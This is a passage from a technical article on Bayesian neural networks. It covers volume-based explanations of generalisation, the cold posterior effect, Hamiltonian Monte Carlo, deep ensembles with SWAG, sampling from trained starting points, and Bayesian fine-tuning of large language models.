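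Mingard and colleagues' experiments more clearly support an effect of data size. With 1,000 MNIST training images and squared-error loss, Gaussian process draws made about twice as many errors as Adagrad. With 10,000 images, they made 1.4 times as many. So the gap between random fits and gradient training seems to shrink with more data, but at different rates for different tasks.

Pakman and colleagues point out that their networks differ from typical ones in having binary weights and moderate size. They also trained the networks with Adam and a special procedure for learning binary weights, rather than with plain SGD. Their results show that the volume hypothesis fails for these networks on small datasets and comes closer to holding on larger ones, but not that it ever holds fully.

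### Measuring the volume around one network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) test versions of the volume hypothesis by estimating the volume of weight space close to one trained network, since nobody can count the settings of a large network with continuous weights. They think the strongest version, that training samples from the posterior, is probably false, partly because SGD has the wrong distribution within a basin. They find it more plausible that a basin's volume determines how likely training is to end there.

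Another version they endorse compares two regions $U$ and $V$ that both have low training loss. If $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting weights, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{training ends in }U)}{P(\text{training ends in }V)}=\log\frac{\mu_0(U)}{\mu_0(V)}+\log\frac{\rho_U}{\rho_V},$$

where $\rho_U$ and $\rho_V$ are the average factors by which training has raised the probability density in each region. The hypothesis is that the first term, the ratio of volumes, is larger than the second. This allows the optimiser to have preferences of its own, provided that differences in volume outweigh them.

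To estimate a volume, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights and move in a random direction $u$ until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, usually an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats. If this distance is $r(u)$ and the network has $d$ parameters, the region's ordinary volume is proportional to the average of $r(u)^d$ over all directions. They also weight the region by the distribution of starting weights, which keeps the result finite when some directions don't affect the predictions.

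The power $d$ makes this average hard to estimate. With a million parameters, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about $10^{4{,}321}$ times as much. The average depends on rare long directions that a sample of 100 will almost certainly miss, so the estimate is in practice a lower bound. Scherlis and Belrose raise this bound by sampling flat directions more often, using the running gradient statistics that Adam stores.

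For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that the chance of drawing weights equivalent to the trained ones at random is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or about 39 bits per weight. This is more than the 32 bits commonly used to store a weight. The true probability may be much larger than the estimate, or training may have moved the weights to values that are very unlikely under the starting distribution.

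They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that made it perform badly on a separate set of images while fitting the training data. The estimated volume of the neighbourhood around this network was smaller than that around a normally trained one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis concerns the total volume of all networks that generalise badly, and there may be vastly more of those than of networks that generalise well. Comparing one neighbourhood of each kind cannot show which total is larger, or whether volume determines which kind SGD finds.

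## Whether averaging over the posterior beats one trained network

A training run that sampled perfectly from the posterior would still return only one function. Since 2020, several groups have directly tested the separate question of whether averaging over the full posterior predicts better than one trained network.

### Three predictors compared

Suppose the posterior for some quantity is Gaussian with variance $v$, and the true value is distributed according to that posterior. The posterior mean, which is also the mode, has expected squared error $v$. A single draw has an error of $2v$, because the draw and the truth each deviate from the mean independently. The average of $M$ independent draws deviates from the mean with variance $v/M$, so its expected squared error is

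$$v\Big(1+\frac1M\Big).$$

Ten draws give $1.1v$ and a hundred give $1.01v$. No number of draws beats the mode in this case.

In classification, averaging over the full posterior can give better predictions than using the mode. In the earlier logistic example, the log-odds had mean 4 and standard deviation 3. The table adds the expected log loss, where log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs.

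| Predictor | Squared error, Gaussian quantity | Log loss, logistic example |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | $v$ | 0.52 |
| One posterior draw | $2v$ | 0.73 |
| Full posterior average | $v$ | 0.38 |

A perfect sampler that ran only once would therefore do worse than the mode on both measures. To get the benefit of Bayesian prediction, we would have to run it many times and average the predictions.

Averaging also helps when the networks are not posterior draws. The negative logarithm is convex, so the log loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the individual predictions. If a posterior average beats one network, that is therefore weak evidence that the posterior is the right distribution to average over. A stricter test compares the posterior average with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks from several ordinary training runs.

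### The cold posterior effect

In the first large test, averaging over the posterior did worse than using one trained network. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 that classified CIFAR-10 images and a text network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They used Langevin dynamics with momentum and minibatch gradients. To keep the simulation accurate, they rescaled the steps in each layer and ran the sampler in cycles. They reduced the step size towards zero within each cycle and kept the weights from the end of it.

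At $T=1$, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and cross-entropy both improved significantly at temperatures below 0.1. Even at $T=10^{-4}$, the average was better than both the $T=1$ average and the single SGD network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this pattern the cold posterior effect.

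A temperature of $10^{-4}$ counts each of the 50,000 training images 10,000 times and divides the variance of a Gaussian prior by 10,000. A Gaussian posterior would become 100 times narrower in every direction. The cold average still beat a single network, so the problem at $T=1$ was what the sampler was averaging over, not averaging itself.

Earlier papers had also used cold posteriors, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues traced one temperature of $1/\sqrt N$ to a programming mistake and found unintended tempering in another group's original code. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at $T=1$.

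They also checked whether their sampler was at fault. In Langevin dynamics the momenta have a known distribution, so departures from it can indicate simulation errors. In a second check, they used small networks and synthetic data generated from the prior. The minibatch sampler agreed closely with a more exact method, and both predicted best at $T=1$, as expected in theory when the data come from the assumed model and prior. This check did not show whether the real datasets violated the model's assumptions or the sampler was inaccurate on the larger networks.

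### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on whole datasets

The more exact method was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. With an added momentum vector $m$, the particle's total energy is

$$H(\theta,m)=N J(\theta)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2 .$$

Each iteration has three stages:

1. Draw a random Gaussian momentum.
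2. Simulate the particle's motion for many small steps, using the gradient over all the data.
3. Accept the end point with probability $\min\{1,\exp(H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}})\}$, and otherwise stay at the old position.

Exact motion would conserve the energy, so the algorithm would accept every end point. Taking finite steps introduces an error, which the third stage corrects and minibatch samplers normally don't. The algorithm needs a full pass through the data for every small step.

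In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, for this computation. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, estimated that some of the CIFAR-10 chains took more than 60 million passes through the data. An ordinary training run might take 200 passes, so 60 million would be enough for 300,000 runs.

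Contrary to the earlier result, the HMC average at $T=1$ predicted better than both standard training and deep ensembles, and cooling was not necessary for good performance. The choice of prior had a limited effect, and Gaussian priors worked well. Deep ensembles came closer to HMC's predictions than mean-field variational inference did, even though they are not designed to approximate the posterior. Mean-field inference is designed to do so, by fitting an independent Gaussian to each weight.

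Izmailov and colleagues found that the HMC average lost this advantage on shifted data, performing surprisingly poorly on corrupted inputs. A plausible explanation is that the training data leave some directions in weight space undetermined. Suppose 100 pixels are black in every training image, and the weights attached to them have a prior standard deviation of 0.2. At the mode, weight decay sets those weights to zero, so noise in the pixels has no effect. In posterior draws, the weights keep their prior spread, so noise that moves each pixel by 0.5 changes the signal in a typical draw by about $0.2\times0.5\times\sqrt{100}=1$. In a linear classifier, averaging over draws would reduce the confidence without changing the favoured class, but in a deep network the changes pass through nonlinear layers and need not cancel.

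The chains also may not have covered the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that one long chain represented it about as well as several shorter ones, which is reassuring, but all the chains could have missed the same regions. Jordahn and colleagues note that other researchers have since questioned the coverage. Gaps in coverage would affect predictions if the chains missed basins that compute different functions, but not if they missed only reordered copies of the same network.

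Small experiments are a reason for caution about HMC in general. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted a wavy one-dimensional function from 500 noisy points. With one hidden layer, HMC was more accurate than mean-field variational inference at every width they tried, up to 2,000 units. But its uncertainty bands were too narrow, and in a test on inputs outside the training range they covered the true function almost nowhere. Going from one hidden layer to six made HMC more than 15 times slower with ReLU units and more than 30 times slower with sigmoid units, without improving its predictions. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the chains may have explored the posterior poorly, so overconfidence in an HMC result can come from the sampler as well as the model.

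### Rival explanations for the benefit of cooling

Data augmentation was the main cause of the cold posterior effect in the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues. Image classifiers are usually trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, which makes it unclear how many observations one photograph represents. If a photograph and its variants were worth five independent examples, the correct likelihood would be the usual one raised to the fifth power, which is similar to setting $T=1/5$.

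However, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the cold posterior effect persisted under a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation. So although augmentation can produce the effect, it cannot be the only cause.

Another explanation, associated with Laurence Aitchison, is that the usual likelihood ignores how people curate datasets. Suppose curators keep an image only when ten annotators independently give it the same label. If the model gives that label probability $p$, the probability that all ten annotators choose it is $p^{10}$. A likelihood that counts one label per image therefore gives a log-likelihood one tenth the correct size, and a temperature of 0.1 would multiply it by ten. The match is not exact, because the usual cold posterior also sharpens the prior.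 On this account, a correct likelihood would make cooling unnecessary.

A poor prior could have a similar effect. Independent Gaussian priors on the weights are convenient, but they may give too much probability to implausible functions. Using a minibatch sampler, Fortuin and colleagues found that priors with heavier tails could improve predictions and weaken the cold posterior effect.

Reinforcement learning provides similar evidence. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied agents that learn to predict the future reward of each action. They tuned the settings on one small arcade game at $T=1$. This should have favoured that temperature, but colder posteriors performed better even on that game. Data augmentation cannot explain the result, because they used none.

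Van der Vaart and colleagues found that the weights of trained agents had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace distribution improved performance, and a prior learned from other tasks improved it further. The prediction errors also did not follow the Gaussian distribution used in the likelihood, so the likelihood was misspecified too.

The remaining possible explanation is approximate inference. In the earlier two-parameter model $y=abx$, moving one standard deviation along the straight Gaussian incurred a penalty of about 312 nats, because the valley of good fits curves away from that line. The penalty grows with the fourth power of the distance. At $T=0.1$ the Gaussian is $\sqrt{10}$ times narrower, so the penalty falls by a factor of 100, to about 3 nats. Cooling here compensates for a bad approximation, so its benefit is not evidence against the exact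 posterior.

Duffield and colleagues tested several methods on the film reviews, using a text network with 2.7 million weights. Gaussian approximations showed a strong cold posterior effect, while minibatch samplers showed a very mild one. When they ran several sampling chains in parallel, lowering the temperature made the predictions worse.

Cheng and colleagues made the broadest comparison, combining four families of priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) with several inference methods at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with three runs per setting and no data augmentation.

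The inference method mattered much more than the prior. Within each method, the accuracy curves for the four priors nearly coincided. Mean-field variational inference had a pronounced cold posterior effect and the weakest overall performance, even at its best temperatures. The Laplace approximation gave good log scores but poor calibration. Methods that train a group of networks while pushing them apart were less sensitive to temperature and often matched or beat a single SGD network.

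This study supports choosing the inference method before experimenting with simple priors. It does not show that priors are unimportant, since Cheng and colleagues fixed the scale of each prior and did not test priors designed for a particular architecture. Temperature may have had little effect on groups of networks because it changes the width of the posterior, and a limited number of networks can't represent that width across millions of weights.

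These tests suggest that the cold posterior effect has several causes. With Gaussian approximations, the approximation causes much of the effect. With careful sampling, the effect is often small without data augmentation, but a wrong prior or likelihood can still produce it. The 2020 result was a good reason for caution about Bayesian neural networks as people then built them, but it was not good evidence that exact averaging does worse than a single network.

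### Deep ensembles and the width of each basin

Deep ensembles are the simplest strong alternative to a single network. Each member approximates a local mode, so the ensemble averages over several basins but does not account for the width of each one. Averaging within each basin as well should bring the ensemble closer to the posterior average.

Jordahn and colleagues tested this on images, text and molecules. They trained each network 30 times and built ensembles of up to 20 members. One of the methods they used to add width around a trained network was SWAG, which runs SGD from that network at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights it visits. SWA uses only the mean of those weights.

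The table gives their results for WRN-28-10, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The log score is the average log probability of the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. Memory is approximate and is given as a multiple of the storage needed for one network.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Log score | Calibration error | Memory | Network evaluations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
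| One network | 94.7% | −0.215 | 3.3% | 1 | 1 |
| One network, SWA | 95.3% | −0.191 | 3.0% | 1 | 1 |
| One network, SWAG | 95.2% | −0.146 | 0.6% | 25 | 200 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 95.8% | −0.134 | 0.8% | 5 | 5 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 96.1% | −0.120 | 0.7% | 20 | 20 |
| Ensemble of 20, SWAG | 95.8% | −0.127 | 0.9% | 500 | 200 |

The ensemble of 20 made about a quarter fewer errors than one network, and its calibration error was about a fifth as large. Most of this gain came from the first five members.

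For a single network, SWA, which uses the mean of the weights along the SGD path, raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points without averaging any predictions. SWAG averages predictions over a Gaussian around that mean, which reduced the calibration error from 3.0% to 0.6% but did not improve accuracy further. In the logistic example, averaging also corrected the confidence without changing the favoured class.

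SWAG on one network takes less training than an ensemble of 20 networks, but at prediction time it stores more numbers and has a worse log score. After the original 200 passes through the data, SWAG needed 25 more, or 525 more if we count the search over 21 learning rates. Training the ensemble takes up to 4,000 passes.

In large ensembles, the added width usually made predictions on ordinary test data worse, perhaps partly because the team tuned each network's Gaussian separately. If every member is already well calibrated, averaging members that disagree lowers confidence and makes the ensemble underconfident. The results for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, fit this explanation. As the number of SWAG members rose from 1 to 20, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 79.4%, but calibration error also rose, from 2.0% to 7.9%.

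Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Using more than 200 samples brought no improvement, and when they tuned the weight of each member, the best weights were almost exactly equal. Shrinking the Gaussians helped in nearly every case they tried, which is another instance of the cold posterior effect. Ensembles with added width were slightly better at recognising inputs from outside the training distribution.

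These experiments provide little evidence about the exact posterior, because the Gaussian approximations are crude and some cover only the last layer. SWAG's gains also don't show that SGD with a constant learning rate samples from the posterior, because the learning rate was chosen to give the best log score on validation data, not to match the posterior's width.

### Sampling from trained starting points

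A sampler can follow curved valleys in the loss that a Gaussian approximation cannot fit, but from a random start it may spend most of its time reaching a good region. Recent methods therefore train several networks first and start a sampling chain at each one.

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, run each chain for 50,000 steps to adjust it and another 10,000 to collect samples. The chain must adjust partly because it starts from trained weights near a mode, which lies outside the typical set. Each step uses two gradients over the full dataset, so one chain needs 120,000 of them. The method omits HMC's accept-or-reject stage, which allows larger steps but introduces a small bias.

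The table compares four predictors on small networks, listing accuracy first and log score second. The columns for one network and one chain are averages over the members of the ensemble.

| Task and number of weights | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7,452 | 91.6%, −0.299 | 93.9%, −0.209 | 95.6%, −0.179 | 97.0%, −0.129 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 61,706 | 89.0%, −0.361 | 91.9%, −0.225 | 91.8%, −0.227 | 92.5%, −0.216 |
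| Film reviews, 55,778 | 77.9%, −0.591 | 75.4%, −0.583 | 78.1%, −0.562 | 78.2%, −0.481 |

On Fashion-MNIST, averaging along one chain worked as well as a deep ensemble. On the film reviews, a single chain lost accuracy, but the ensemble of chains had a much better log score than the deep ensemble. On a regression problem about protein structures, training the ensemble took 12 minutes and sampling took another 20. An earlier method that also started its chains at trained networks took 153 minutes to sample.

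Unlike Jordahn and colleagues, Sommer and colleagues found that exploring around each member usually improved an ensemble. The difference may come from the better sampler or from the weaker networks. An accuracy of 91.6% on MNIST is far below what a good convolutional network achieves, so there was more room for improvement. The method is hard to apply to large datasets because it computes gradients on all the data.

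*Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (Schlager, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) uses minibatches instead. The optimiser AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradients, and the method uses these to scale the sampler's steps, with no separate adjustment period. On CIFAR-10, the method reached about 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for a deep ensemble, and the best variant improved the log score from −0.305 to −0.258.

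A sampler without the AdamW scaling reached almost the same accuracy, so most of that gain came from sampling itself. Schlager and colleagues report each sampler's best result from a range of step sizes, which may overstate the advantage over the ensemble.

A method can predict well without sampling the posterior. In *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also start from trained networks, and report better results than SGD and deep ensembles on image classification and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. But they raise the likelihood to the power $1/N$, which gives the whole dataset the weight of one average example. They call this a cold posterior, although it makes the likelihood flatter, not sharper. The gains are therefore evidence for averaging over networks near a trained one, but not for averaging over the posterior.

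### Large language models

Storing and running many complete copies of a language model usually takes too much memory and compute, so the available experiments change only a small part of the model.

Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a series of books. After each book they computed a Laplace approximation to the posterior and used it as the prior for the next. The loss on earlier books stayed low, whereas with ordinary gradient descent it soon rose. This use of the posterior involves no averaging, because the predictions come from one set of weights.

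One experiment tested averaging on Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters. It used ten parallel sampling chains to fine-tune the 218 million parameters in the last attention layer on science textbooks, then averaged the predictions of the ten resulting models. If the models share the unchanged parameters, the ensemble stores about 10 billion numbers, only a quarter more than one model, but it still requires ten fine-tuning runs.

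In the test, the models completed 100 scientific statements in English and the same statements in Samoan, which the textbooks did not contain. Disagreement among an ensemble's members can be measured as the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This difference is always zero for a single model, so only its total entropy is available. The detection score below is the probability that a random Samoan statement receives a higher uncertainty than a random English one.

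| Model | Detection score | Loss on English statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| One model fine-tuned with SGD | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten chains, total entropy | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ten chains, disagreement | 0.95 | 4.40 |

The ensemble was much better than the single SGD model at recognising unfamiliar text, but worse at predicting familiar text. Averaging cannot raise the log loss above the members' average, so the ten models must have had a higher average loss on familiar text than the SGD model.

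A single long chain did not improve detection of unfamiliar text, and Duffield and colleagues suspect the chain stayed in one mode. So the benefit seems to come from several separately trained models. Their main comparison has no ensemble of ten ordinary SGD runs, so it cannot show whether the sampler's added noise contributed anything.
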